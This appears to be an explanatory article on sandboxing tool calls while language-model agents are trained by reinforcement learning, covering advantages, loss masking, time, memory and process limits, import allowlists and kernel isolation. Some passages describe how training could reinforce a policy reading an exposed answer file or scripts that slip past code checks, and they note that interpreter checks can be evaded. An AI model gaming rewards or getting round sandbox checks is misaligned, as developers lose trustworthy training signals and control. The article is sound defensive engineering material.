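# Sandboxing tool calls while language-model agents are trained by reinforcement learning

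## How a tool call becomes training data

In reinforcement learning, a language model tries a task, a program scores the attempt, and training software adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody has to write solutions for the model to copy, as long as there is a way to check solutions.

A model's attempt at a task may consist of text alone, but in many current training runs it also contains tool calls. These are pieces of the model's output that outside software parses and executes, such as a Python script, a shell command, or a web request. The model reads the text that comes back, called the tool result, before it continues writing. This text includes any error messages. The code runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can do.

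Researchers call the model under training the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible next output a probability. A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt, with the model's outputs and the tool results in order. In Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a coding model, the policy samples each action from π(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁), where x is the task, the a's are the model's earlier actions and the y's are the tools' responses. The next action therefore depends partly on whatever the sandbox returns, including a refusal.

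### One rollout, call by call

In an invented task, the model must count the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000 that are divisible by 3 or 7, but not both. In one rollout, it makes three Python calls.

| Call | What the code does | What happens | Text returned to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts the cases up to 100, as a check | Runs normally | 39 |
| 2 | Imports a module for web requests, to look the answer up | A checker rejects the code before it runs | Error: this import is not allowed |
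| 3 | Loops over the numbers up to 10,000 but never advances its counter | The sandbox kills it at the time limit | Error: time limit exceeded |

The model then stops using code. It adds the 3,333 multiples of 3 to the 1,428 multiples of 7, subtracts the 476 common multiples twice, and answers 3,809, which is correct.

In *AgentMath*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model that marks off its code with a pair of tags. When the model completes a block of code, generation pauses while a sandbox runs it. The output is added to the model's context between a second pair of tags, and generation resumes. On complex problems, the average during training was about 27 calls and 24,000 tokens per rollout (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

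A parser first looks for a tool call in the model's output, and it reads the syntax literally. In *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026), another system with a Python tool, code runs only if its pair of tags is complete and well formed, so a script with a missing closing tag stays ordinary text and never reaches the sandbox. Other systems use structured calls. *Sandbox Fusion Tool Integration*, part of the documentation for the training framework verl, defines a Python tool whose calls have one required field, a string named "code".

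Tool calls often run on different machines from the model. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) moved execution to five CPU nodes and cut overall training time by about 39%. Luo and colleagues spread it over a cluster of isolated workers, which cut the delay per call from 175 seconds to 1.2. The sandbox in such a run is a separate networked service that can have its own faults.

The result of a tool call is appended to the model's context. *ReToolSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) writes this as cₜ₊₁ = [cₜ; aₜ; oₜ], where the new context is the old context followed by the model's action and then the observation, which may be output or an error. Its model, which learns to write database queries, repeats this loop until it gives a final answer or has used eight turns. When the model reaches its limit in *CoRT* (2025), a hint is instead appended that it should continue without Python.

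### From rewards to advantages

When the rollout ends, a program computes its reward, a single number. For a maths task, the reward can simply be 1 for an answer equivalent to the known one and 0 for any other. Many systems add terms for tool use. Luo and colleagues give correct rollouts a bonus that grows with the number of code calls, up to a cap, so someone has to decide whether a refused call counts. *CoRT* penalises responses in which every code execution fails. That penalty would not apply to the rollout above, because its first call ran.

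A reward of 1 means little in isolation, since the task may be one that the model always solves. Training software therefore samples several rollouts for the same task, which form a group, and compares their rewards with one another. The most common method in the systems described here is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It gives each rollout i in a group of n an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

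A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Older methods trained a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. Verma (2026) explains in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that the group mean provides this estimate without a second network and also cancels out the task's difficulty, because every rollout in the group faced the same task.

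Suppose the model makes four attempts at the counting task and only the rollout above gets it right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The squared deviations average (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4 = 0.1875, and the square root of that is 0.433. So the successful rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Software that divides by n − 1 when it computes a standard deviation arrives at 1.5 and −0.5.)

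*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when only one rollout in a group of n succeeds, it receives an advantage of √(n − 1) and each failure receives −1/√(n − 1). The success therefore counts for more as the group grows. In the paper's groups of 32, the advantages are 5.57 and −0.18, and one lucky rollout supplies most of what the model learns from that task at that step. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Pu, Li and colleagues calculate that for a task the policy solves 5% of the time, a group of eight has a 34% chance of containing both a success and a failure, and a group of 32 has an 81% chance.

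Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation, arguing that doing so magnifies small differences in behaviour when every rollout in a group is equally correct. Without the division, one of the four attempts would have an advantage of 0.75 and the other three would have −0.25.

### Which tokens the update trains on

A policy update is one change of the model's weights, computed from a batch of scored rollouts. In its simplest form it moves the weights in the direction

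(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ Mᵢₜ · Aᵢ · ∇ log π(token t of rollout i | everything before it)

The gradient term, ∇ log π, is the change in the weights that would make a given token more probable. The advantage Aᵢ determines whether the update makes the token more or less probable, and how strongly. The loss mask Mᵢₜ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens a tool returned, and N is the number of tokens whose mask is 1. Most implementations add a clip, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% in one round of updates, and many add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

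Kakkar and colleagues argue that without the mask, the policy would learn to predict the rows that a database returns, which rewards memorising the database, and the update would include contributions from tokens the model didn't generate. The mask also follows from the probability of a whole rollout, which is the product of the probabilities of the model's own tokens and the probabilities of the tool results given the calls. Only the model's token probabilities depend on the weights, so the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the weights has no terms for the tool results.

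Tool results are excluded from the loss but stay in the context. Every later token depends on them, so a policy can learn what to do after an error message without learning to produce error messages. The model generates the tool calls itself, so they count toward the loss whether or not the code ran. Luo and colleagues apply the advantage to the reasoning and the code and mask the interpreter's output. *R1-Code-Interpreter* likewise trains only on tokens that the model generated.

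The standard group comparison scores whole rollouts, not single calls, so in the counting task the advantage of 1.73 applies to every token the model wrote in that rollout. The forbidden import and the endless loop contributed nothing, but they get the same advantage as the useful first call and the correct arithmetic at the end. If the final answer had been wrong, all of them, including the useful call, would have received −0.58.

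After the update, the new weights go to the software that generates the next batch. The method assumes that the rollouts came from the policy it is updating, or from a very recent version of it. Verma warns that large, unmeasured staleness corrupts the training signal without any visible error. Cursor sends new weights to its generating machines while rollouts are still in progress, so the first and last tool calls of a long rollout may come from slightly different policies.

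### Why training needs limits of its own

A finished model with the same tools also needs a sandbox, but training puts more strain on the sandbox, partly because the policy has to try different actions. If every rollout in a group does the same thing, the group yields no advantages, so developers sample with considerable randomness. Pu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0.9 in training and 0.6 for their entry on a public leaderboard. At the higher setting, the policy will sometimes write code that the finished model seldom would.

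Each step of their main run used 2,880 rollouts, which averaged 42.5 turns over the whole run. That is roughly 122,000 turns per update, so an accident that happens once in ten thousand turns would happen about a dozen times per step. No person can read that much code before it runs. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *Orchard* that this kind of work requires thousands of separate environments running at once, each with its own resource and network isolation requirements. Cursor runs hundreds of thousands of environments per cluster, each in its own virtual machine.

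The biggest difference from deployment is that training changes the policy. A destructive script written by a deployed model does its damage once, but if a rollout containing that script scores well during training, the update makes similar scripts more probable, and the next batch comes from the altered policy. This can happen even when the reward doesn't refer to the behaviour. Cursor saw its model start to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or use the terminal as its only tool, and reports that it occasionally added rewards during training to correct habits that emerged this way. Those habits are little more than a nuisance, but if a sandbox leaves the answer file readable, the same process can reinforce reading it. A rollout that does so gets a very large advantage if it is the only one out of 32.

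### Refused, stopped and denied

A sandbox can block an action at several points, and the point matters because it determines how much has already happened.

A refused call is the simplest case, because a rule rejects it before it runs and there is nothing to undo. The query tool that Kakkar and colleagues built accepts only two kinds of statement, both for reading data, and returns errors to the model in structured form. Cursor checks the arguments of some tool calls more strictly in training than in its product.

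A stopped call did start, and a limit ended it. When a command overruns its timeout in the service that Peng and colleagues describe, the sandbox kills the entire process tree, so that no child process survives the parent. Files that the command had already written, or requests it had already sent, are another matter; killing the process does not take them back. (A call may also die because a server crashed. That is a fault in the infrastructure, and Pu and colleagues quarantine such rollouts, leaving them out of both the group comparison and the update.)

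The sandbox can also deny a single operation and let the rest of the call continue. All internet traffic from Cursor's training environments, for example, passes through a proxy that enforces rules on individual requests. With a proxy like this, a script can have one request blocked and still run to the end. If the script catches the error and prints a default value, the tool result may look normal.

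In the counting task, the second call counts as refused, because the checker reads the code before it runs, and the third counts as stopped. The classification depends as much on how the sandbox enforces its rules as on the code. If the sandbox had enforced the import ban inside the Python interpreter, the second call would have contained a denied operation instead. Any lines above the import would have run, and a script with an error handler could have continued without the module. Two sandboxes that forbid the same modules can therefore return different text for the same call, which changes the context in which the policy trains.

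## Limits on time, memory, processes and output

The third call in the counting task entered an infinite loop, so the limit had to come from outside the script. On Linux, which most sandboxes run, the limit can come from the kernel, the core of the operating system that allocates processor time and memory. It can also come from a supervisor, the ordinary program that started the script and is waiting for its output. Most sandboxes use both, and how much information the model receives about the failure depends on which one stops the script.

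### Wall-clock time and processor time

A wall-clock timeout needs only a supervisor with a timer. When the time runs out, the supervisor kills the script with SIGKILL, a signal that a program cannot catch or ignore.

Liao, Zhao and Cao (2026), in *UnifiedPlayers*, trained three language models together, one to set mathematics problems, one to solve them using Python, and one to write programs that check the solutions. Their sandbox, from the tool library VerlTool, limits every Python call to 10 seconds and 512 MB of memory. It kills a call that exceeds either limit, records a failure, and returns the exit status (a number that describes how the process ended) to the model. The solving model's prompt mentions a strict timeout without giving its length, while the checking model's prompt gives it as 5 seconds, half of what the sandbox allows.

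The limit also keeps training from stalling, since a single endless loop could otherwise hold up a problem indefinitely. Each problem in that system requires 192 runs of checking programs, because four programs each examine six versions of each of eight solutions. At 10 seconds apiece, the runs could use 32 minutes of sandbox time.

The kernel can count processor time instead. Under a per-process CPU limit, it sends a warning signal when the process reaches the limit and SIGKILL at a second, higher threshold. A script that sleeps for an hour uses almost no processor time, so it would stay within a 10-second CPU limit, while a script with four busy threads would reach that limit in 2.5 seconds. Each child process also starts its own count at zero. A CPU limit can therefore supplement a wall-clock timeout but can't replace it.

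Sandboxes can also limit processor cores. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Its example session gives a container 4 cores and 4,096 MB of memory. A container is a group of processes with its own files and limits that shares a kernel with other containers. Container software usually enforces a core limit by pausing the processes once they have used their share of processor time in a short period, often a tenth of a second, and resuming them in the next. The code takes longer but the limit causes no error, so the model gets no sign of it unless the call times out.

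### Memory, processes and disk

The older Unix limits apply to each process separately. Control groups, a newer kernel feature, limit a set of processes as a whole, and any process a member starts joins the set automatically. The two kinds of limit produce different messages.

| Resource | Limit on a single process | Limit on everything the call starts | What usually comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
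| Processor | Seconds of CPU time | Share of the cores | An exit status, or only a delay |
| Memory | Address space | Total memory in use | A Python MemoryError, or a bare exit status |
| Processes | Number per user account | Number per control group | "Resource temporarily unavailable" |
| Disk | Size of any one file | Size of the filesystem | "File too large" or "No space left on device" |

A per-process memory limit makes an allocation fail, so Python raises a MemoryError and the model receives a traceback showing which line failed. But the limit counts the memory a process has reserved, and some numerical libraries reserve far more than they use. A script that starts ten worker processes also gets ten times the allowance.

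A control group measures the total memory its processes actually use. When the total reaches the cap and the kernel can't free any memory, it kills a process in the group, generally the largest. The process dies by SIGKILL and leaves no traceback. Its exit status shows only that signal 9 ended it, which Python reports as −9 and a shell as 137. A wall-clock timeout leaves the same number. Unless the supervisor adds an explanation, the model's input doesn't show whether the code ran too long, which calls for a faster algorithm, or used too much memory, which calls for smaller batches of data.

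Liao and colleagues return standard output, standard error and the exit status to the model. In *Self-Evolve With a Reference*, by the same three researchers, the sandbox returns standard output. If a model receives only standard output, it has to infer from an empty result that the kernel or the supervisor killed its script.

Limits on the number of processes are mainly meant to stop fork bombs, programs that keep starting copies of themselves until the machine can't start anything else. The older kind of limit counts all the processes of a user account, so sandboxes that share an account also share the allowance. It normally doesn't apply to root, the administrator account, and DSec's example session runs as root. A control group's limit counts only the processes in that group, and it applies to root too.

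Researchers tend to add disk limits after an accident. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested whether models small enough to run on one graphics card could reproduce known software flaws. In a preliminary run, the smallest model entered a loop that filled the writable disk. The researchers then made the main filesystem read-only and put two temporary directories on filesystems of fixed size, 8 GB and 2 GB, so that only the task directory stayed writable on disk. Both fixed-size filesystems are held in memory, so files written there normally count toward a memory cap as well.

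### Why killing the first process is not enough

Suppose the model writes a shell command that starts a web server in the background and then runs a test, and the test hangs. If the supervisor kills only the shell, the shell's child processes, the server and the test, keep running. Linux assigns them a new parent, and they use processor time that other calls need. The server may also still occupy the network port that the model's next attempt will need.

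The orphans can even keep the call from returning after the timeout has killed the shell. They inherited the pipe that carries the script's output, and the pipe closes only when every process that can write to it has exited or closed its end. A supervisor that reads until the pipe closes will therefore keep waiting for them.

A common remedy is to start the script in its own session, a Unix grouping that child processes inherit. The session begins with one process group, and a single signal can reach every process in it. The signal reaches most descendants, but it misses any that start their own sessions, as many background services do, and it can miss jobs that an interactive shell has placed in separate groups.

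Following the tree from parent to child can also miss processes, because orphans are no longer linked to the script and a process can start new ones while the supervisor is still listing them. Control groups avoid both problems because a process can't leave its group without permission, and recent kernels can kill a whole group with one command. Killing the first process in a container usually has the same effect, because the kernel then kills every other process in that container's process namespace.

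In DSec, several shell sessions can run in one sandbox at once. Each session has its own process tree, and when the session ends, a proxy inside the sandbox terminates that tree without stopping the other sessions.

### Output

An agent on DSec once ran `yes`, a Unix command that keeps printing the letter y until something stops it. DSec records output so that users can fetch it later, and the recording grew to tens of gigabytes. The command needs hardly any memory, so a memory cap would not have stopped it.

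Supervisors also truncate output so that it fits into the model's context. A supervisor needs to keep reading past the limit and discard the excess, because a Linux pipe holds only 64 KB by default. If the supervisor stops reading, the pipe fills up and the script waits at its next print statement until it reaches the time limit. The model then sees a timeout error, even though the problem was too much output.

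When the supervisor truncates the combined output, keeping some of the beginning and some of the end is safer than keeping only the first few thousand characters. Python normally prints the traceback last, so a cut at the end may remove the only part that explains the failure.

A killed script can return less than it printed. When its output goes to a pipe, Python collects text in a buffer before sending it, and SIGKILL destroys whatever is still in the buffer. A script that has printed forty lines of intermediate results before exceeding its time limit may return an empty string. Running Python in unbuffered mode prevents this but slows the script slightly.

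### Caps on turns, calls and code length

The program that runs the rollout counts turns and tokens, so it can enforce these caps without the kernel. Systems differ in what they do when a rollout reaches a cap.

In *CodeDance*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images by writing Python to crop, mark or measure them. They allowed six turns in training and ten in evaluation. In one training log, the model receives a message that it has reached the turn limit and should answer from its analysis so far without using any more tools. It answers correctly, so the rollout still earns a reward.

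*Self-Evolve With a Reference* allows eight turns and is stricter about unfinished rollouts. A rollout that runs out of length or time before giving a final answer counts as missing and earns zero. The system also caps a code block at 1,024 characters, or about 25 lines of 40 characters. That is enough for a loop or an equation solver, but it rules out longer programs with several helper functions, even if they would run quickly.

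The reward can also include a cap. The same system trains a second model to propose tasks, and rewards it partly for tasks on which the solver makes many Python calls. Only the first four calls in each rollout count, so the second model earns no extra reward for tasks that prompt more.

### Settings in published systems

| System | Purpose | Limits | What later calls can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-Evolve With a Reference* | Training, mathematics | 30 s and 1 GB per call; 8 turns; 4,096 output tokens per turn; 1,024 characters of code | No interpreter state |
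| Liao and colleagues | Training, mathematics | 10 s and 512 MB per call | No interpreter state |
| Song and colleagues | Training, images | 6 turns in training, 10 in evaluation | Variables and images |
| Huang and colleagues, example session | Training and evaluation, general | 4,096 MB; 4 cores; stops after 300 s idle | Files, installed packages and running services |
| García-Carrasco and colleagues | Evaluation, software flaws | 7,200 s per run; 8 GB and 2 GB temporary directories; no cap on steps or submissions | Files |

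The 10- and 30-second limits apply to one call, while the 7,200-second limit covers a whole run, including the time the model spends writing. In DSec's example, the platform reclaims a sandbox after it has been idle for 300 seconds. A rollout in *Self-Evolve With a Reference* has eight turns of at most 30 seconds each, so it can occupy the sandbox for at most four minutes.

This table shows which limits developers chose, but mostly not whether they chose well. Papers on training systems tend to list the limits in an appendix and leave out what else the developers tried. García-Carrasco and colleagues, however, give a reason for both their disk limits and their time cap.

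### Stateless calls and persistent sessions

A stateless sandbox starts a new interpreter for each call. If the first call loads a table and the second needs it, the second has to load it again, and the loading time counts toward its time limit. But stopping a call can do little harm to later ones, because they would have started new interpreters anyway.

Persistent sessions avoid that repetition. In the CodeDance sandbox, a crop that the model makes in one turn is available in the next. Each DSec sandbox keeps file edits, installed packages and running services for as long as it exists. The median lifetime for containers is 17.4 minutes, and the longest-lived 1% last more than three hours.

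A timeout is more destructive in a persistent session. If the supervisor kills the interpreter, the variables from every earlier call are lost. The model's context still shows the calls that succeeded, so its next call will probably refer to a variable that no longer exists and fail with an error that has little to do with what it just wrote. Files remain, though some may be half written.

The supervisor could interrupt the code instead, as a person does by pressing Ctrl-C. That keeps the interpreter running but may leave its data partly updated, for example if a loop is stopped after removing half the entries from a list. Some code also catches the interrupt and continues, and long operations inside compiled libraries may not respond to it.

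A third design treats each call as a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. One way is to copy the interpreter process before each call and run the code in the copy. If the call finishes, the session continues in the copy. If it overruns, the supervisor kills the copy and returns to the original, with every earlier variable intact. Linux makes such copies quickly and with little extra memory, because the two processes share memory until one of them changes it. File changes have to be handled separately, for example by collecting the call's writes in a temporary layer that the supervisor discards if the call fails. As with any stopped call, requests that were already sent can't be undone.

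DSec can take incremental snapshots of a sandbox's disk, which DeepSeek uses to let agents build reusable task environments. It can also save a virtual machine's memory and execution state and restore them later, which DeepSeek uses to free memory when a training job has to give up its GPUs temporarily.

Those interruptions used to cause a similar problem. In earlier versions of DeepSeek's pipeline, the loop that drives each rollout ran alongside the training software and stopped when the job lost its processors, while the sandbox kept running. To recover, the system went through a log of commands and reused the recorded result of each completed one instead of running it again. Rerunning a command can repeat its effect, such as appending a line to a file. A call that had timed out might also finish when rerun on a less busy machine, and the session would no longer match the text the model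 had been given. Since its V4.1 model, DeepSeek has run the loop on DSec itself, outside the pool of interruptible machines, so a returning job can reconnect without a replay.

### Four kinds of sandbox at DeepSeek

How a limit works depends on the kind of sandbox enforcing it. DSec offers four kinds, and the researcher or program that creates a sandbox must choose one.

Function calls are for short, stateless jobs such as compiling a program or running a contest solution. They run in containers the platform creates in advance, which avoids most of the start-up time, and the platform tries to clean up after each job. Ordinary containers handle most software-engineering tasks. They start fast and many fit on one machine, but they share a kernel.

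A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. It takes more memory and starts more slowly, but DeepSeek uses it for security tasks and other tasks that need stronger isolation. Full virtual machines use the most resources and are for tasks that need a complete operating system, such as Android or a graphical desktop.

The shared kernel matters because resource limits don't protect it. One agent on DSec searched every file on the system with an ordinary `grep` command. The search reached a special file that exposes kernel data, which triggered a bug and crashed the kernel. No cap on time or memory would have helped. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, so there is a further boundary between such a crash and the physical computer. (File and network rules, which DSec also has, are a separate kind of limit.)

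In a virtual machine, a memory limit is also more like the machine's total memory than a cap on use. The operating system inside generally does little to save memory before it fills up, and it doesn't return free memory to the host unless someone configures it to. In a test with a real training workload, Huang and colleagues cut memory use over time by 21.2% by having the virtual machines clear file data they had not used recently from memory and report the freed memory.

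Such savings matter because DSec runs so many sandboxes. One unit of DSec has about 160 machines, with 30,000 cores and 250 TB of memory in total. It serves about 3 million sandboxes a day, with up to 380,000 running at once, and can create more than 5,000 per second. If all 380,000 had the limits in the example session, those limits would add up to about 1,500 TB of memory and 1.5 million cores, which is six times the memory and fifty times the cores the unit has.

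This works because sandboxes spend most of their time waiting for the model to write something. About 90% of them use, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they requested. But the limits are only maximums, with no guaranteed minimum. A call that runs while many other sandboxes are busy may get much less than its four cores and still have the same number of seconds to finish.

### What limits do to learning and to scores

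Suppose two of four rollouts solve a task, one with a formula and the other with an exhaustive search that takes 12 seconds. With a 30-second limit, both get a reward of 1, and the advantages are +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. With a 10-second limit, the sandbox stops the search before it finishes. If that rollout doesn't recover, only the formula succeeds. The group then has the same rewards as the example in the previous section, so the advantages are 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. The update now makes the search less likely, even though the model wrote the same correct code.

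A tight time limit gives a policy a reason to look for better algorithms, which may be what the developers want, because fast code is useful. But exhaustive search is often more reliable, and a policy that learns to avoid it may replace it with a clever shortcut or a guess.

The risk is greater where no answer key exists. *Self-Evolve With a Reference* treats the most common answer in a group of eight rollouts as correct and excludes rollouts that time out from the vote. Suppose four rollouts find the right answer by a slow search, three agree on a wrong answer, and one gives some other answer. The right answer wins by four votes to three. If two of the searches time out, the wrong answer wins by three to two, so the three rollouts that gave it earn the reward and the two remaining correct ones get nothing. The paper doesn't report this happening, but its rules allow it.

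Some systems penalise failed calls directly. Song and colleagues penalise each turn whose code fails by 0.5 and add a fifth of each turn's total to the total of the turn before. If only the last of three code turns fails, its total is −0.5, the second turn's is −0.1 and the first turn's is −0.02, before the training software rescales them across the batch. If a timeout counts as a failure, this scheme penalises slow code even in a rollout that ends with the right answer.

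All this assumes that the same code always takes the same time, which isn't true on a shared machine. Huang and colleagues ran a chess program next to other work that took up half of a machine's capacity. Each step took 45.2% longer than on an otherwise idle machine. Giving the other work the lowest priority helped by only 3.4% at most, because modern processors run two threads on each core and the threads compete for its circuits. When they also kept the other work off the chess program's cores, the slowdown fell to 17.3%.

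If other code slowed down by as much as the chess program, a call that needs 8 seconds on an idle machine would need 11.6 on the busy one and 9.4 with both protections. With a 10-second limit, it would fail only on the busy machine without the protections. Counting processor time instead of elapsed time would solve only part of the problem. It excludes the time a process spends waiting for a core, but a process uses more processor seconds for the same work when it shares a core or runs at the lower clock speed of a fully loaded chip. A developer can instead leave a margin. *UnifiedPlayers* sets a 5-second target for its checking programs but allows them 10 seconds.

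Time limits can distort measurement in the same way. The benchmark that García-Carrasco and colleagues used normally stops a run after 3,600 seconds. They doubled this to 7,200 because the shorter cap disproportionately cut off the slowest models, which would have biased their comparison of model sizes. These runs were presumably slow because of how fast one graphics card could generate the models' text, not because of the code they executed. The study also found that storing a model's weights at lower precision changed how fast it reached a solution but not what it solved. A short enough cap would make that difference in speed look like a difference in ability. The size of this effect is unknown because all 360 runs in the comparison used the longer cap.

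A direct test of a limit's effect would train or evaluate the same model several times, changing only the limit. Huang and colleagues measured speed, memory use and delay, but not task scores. Liao and colleagues varied their reward weights and the number of checking programs, but kept the sandbox limits at 10 seconds and 512 MB.

The two papers both report scores for an earlier method called Agent0 with the same base models, one with a sandbox limited to 10 seconds and 512 MB and the other with 30 seconds and 1 GB. For one of those models, the scores on all seven mathematics benchmarks are identical to the last decimal. Separate training runs would be unlikely to agree so closely even under the same limits, so both papers most likely report the same runs. If so, the scores can't show whether the larger limits helped.

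## Limits on imports, files, network access and tools

Besides limiting time and memory, sandboxes restrict which tools a call may use, which Python modules it may import, which files it may open and which network addresses it may contact. These permission limits are needed because time and memory limits don't stop a script from reading an answer file, which takes only a few milliseconds and almost no memory.

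Several layers of software can enforce these limits. A parser and a checker read each call before it runs and can reject it. While the code runs, the Python interpreter can block individual operations. Beneath the interpreter, the operating system and the network control what any program can reach.

### Tools and their arguments

A policy can use only the tools that the parser recognises. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to fix bugs in real software. The models have two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that replaces text in a file, and may make only one call per turn.

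In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, Su and Wen (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to search and edit files through the shell. Each response must contain a plan followed by either shell code or a final answer, and each part has a maximum length. The generation software enforces the format by blocking any next token that would break it. A parser then reads the finished response and returns no action if it fits neither form.

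Checking arguments is easy when a tool is narrow, like the read-only query tool that Kakkar and colleagues built. Suppose a tool returns rows from a table and takes two arguments, the table's name and a number of rows up to 100. A checker can cover everything the tool can do by comparing the name with a list and the number with 100. A tool that runs Python may take only one argument, but that argument is a whole program, so confirming that it is a string gives almost no information about what the program will do.

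If the model requests 5,000 rows from the example tool, the checker can refuse the call or return 100 rows without reporting the change. Silent correction is convenient in a finished product, but in training, a successful rollout makes oversized requests more likely because the update trains on the "5000" the model wrote, not the request that ran. Liu and colleagues warn of the same effect when a lenient parser repairs a malformed call.

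A tool can also be the only way for a model to change something. *SPEAR* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system outside reinforcement learning in which one language model improves another's prompt without changing any weights. The first model can write Python to analyse the prompt's errors, but its code sees the prompt as a read-only string, so the model has to call a separate tool to change it. Because every change passes through that tool, the software can track versions and restore the best earlier one when a full evaluation shows a lower score.

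DeepSeek's DSec platform, described by Huang and colleagues, applies a similar idea to its own management functions. Authorised agents can divide a project into subprojects and give each one part of their resource quota. An agent can't grant a permission it doesn't hold, and a subproject can't exceed the limits of the project above it.

### Checking the code before it runs

Suppose a training run allows four Python modules: `json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics`. The model writes this call:

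```python
import json
import statistics

times = json.loads("[12, 15, 11, 30]")
print(statistics.median(times))
```

A checker parses the code into a syntax tree, the structured form that Python builds before it runs a program. Each statement becomes a node with a type. The checker finds two import nodes in the tree and compares the module names with the allowlist. Both `json` and `statistics` are on the list, so the call runs and returns 13.5.

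In a later turn, the model writes:

```python
import json
import urllib.request

def load(address):
    return json.loads(urllib.request.urlopen(address).read())

print("ready")
```

This tree also has two import nodes. For the second, the checker looks up the part of the name before the dot, `urllib`, and doesn't find it on the list. It refuses the whole call before any of the code runs, and can return a message such as "line 2: module urllib is not allowed". It would refuse the call whether or not the code used the module, and this script would not have used it, because it never calls `load`.

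Checking the syntax tree for forbidden imports makes fewer mistakes than searching the code for forbidden words. If the model writes a comment explaining why it isn't using `urllib`, a word search refuses the call, but the syntax tree check allows it because a comment doesn't create an import node. If the code has a syntax error, it can't be parsed, so the checker can return Python's error message without starting a sandbox.

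An allowlist also blocks modules that the developers never thought about, which a list of forbidden modules would let through. But it blocks some harmless code too. The four-module list leaves out `fractions`, so a script that imports it for exact arithmetic fails even if the code is otherwise correct. If the rollout doesn't recover, the update makes that method less likely, just as a tight time limit can make an exhaustive search less likely. Listing the allowed modules in the prompt should prevent some of these failures.

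SPEAR's list has these four plus `collections`, `itertools` and the data libraries `numpy` and `pandas`. SPEAR also blocks network modules and functions that start other programs or run text as code. Its scripts can open files only in a read-only view of the evaluation data and a scratch directory for notes.

Shell code has no import statements to check against a list. Developers can instead use a static filter, which looks for dangerous patterns in the code without running it. Su and Wen's filter rejects recursive deletion and fork bombs. Their operating-system limits would not prevent a recursive deletion inside the task's own directory, because the model needs permission to delete files there, so the filter is meant to catch it. However, a broad pattern would also reject harmless commands, such as one that deletes an old build folder.

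### Limits inside the interpreter

Some facts about a program, such as a file name it computes while running, cannot be found by reading its code. A limit inside the interpreter applies when the program attempts an operation, by which time these facts are known. Developers can replace Python's import function with one that checks the allowlist, or remove functions such as `open`. Python can also call a checking function whenever code opens a file or starts a process, and that function can raise an error to block the operation.

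The result is then a denied operation instead of a refused call, and the same allowlist can have different effects depending on how it is enforced. The `statistics` module imports `fractions` and `decimal`. A checker that reads the model's code doesn't detect those imports, because they are in the library's source. A replaced import function is called for all of them. If it applied the four-module list to each one, `import statistics` would fail even though `statistics` is allowed. Developers have to exempt imports made by libraries, or load the allowed modules before the restriction starts.

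A developer can also leave data out of the interpreter. Lu and colleagues use one set of examples for analysis and a second, the validation set, to choose the best prompt. The model's scripts can read the analysis examples in full. For validation examples, they can see the correct labels, the predictions and whether the two agree, but not the text of the inputs. Because the scripts can't access that text, no rule is needed to stop them from copying it into the prompt.

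### Stability and security

Text and interpreter checks handle mistakes well. They refuse a call within milliseconds and return an error message that identifies the problem. A policy that tries to import a blocked web library can then try something else, instead of waiting a long time for a connection that never opens. A filter can also stop an accidental deletion that would otherwise ruin the rest of the rollout.

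Neither kind of check is a security boundary, meaning a barrier that holds even against hostile code. A text check has to predict from the code what it will do when it runs, and no checker can do that for every possible program. Interpreter checks are vulnerable because they run in the same process as the model's code, with the same memory and rights, and Python is designed to let running code inspect and change much of its own environment.

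Lu and colleagues use a syntax-tree allowlist in their own sandbox, although they describe such allowlists as known to leak. They rely on it only because they trust the model that writes the code and use internal data. If outside users could supply data, they write, the system would need stronger isolation, such as a container. They saw no escape attempts in more than 200 logged runs, but they call this operational experience and not a security evaluation.

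Trusting a check that reads the code is harder to justify in reinforcement learning, because an update can reinforce a script that got past the check by accident. A training sandbox therefore needs limits that don't depend on reading the code correctly.

### A shell sandbox step by step

The operating system can limit access to files and the network. A program must go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection, and the kernel can check each request regardless of the program's language or how it constructed the file name. The strength of this protection depends on how secure the kernel is and how well the developers wrote its rules.

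The sandbox that Su and Wen built for training combines several kernel features with a filter and a timer. It needs no administrator rights and no container software, which is useful on a shared computing cluster. Each piece of shell code goes through these steps:

1. The static filter reads the code and refuses it if it matches one of the dangerous patterns.
2. A launcher starts a new process in its own user namespace and network namespace. A namespace gives a process a separate view of one part of the system. Creating a network namespace normally takes administrator rights, and the user namespace supplies them, but only for what is inside it. The new network namespace has no connection to the outside. The launcher also gives the process an empty input, so a program that asks a question doesn't wait for an answer.
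3. The process sets a flag called "no new privileges". Some programs, such as `sudo`, normally run with more rights than the user who starts them. With the flag set, neither the process nor its descendants can gain rights in this way. The kernel also requires the flag before it lets an ordinary process take the next step.
4. The process installs its file rules with Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files. It can't lift the restriction afterwards, and every process it starts inherits it. The rules allow reading and executing in a fixed list of system directories. In the task's working directory they also allow writing, creating and deleting.
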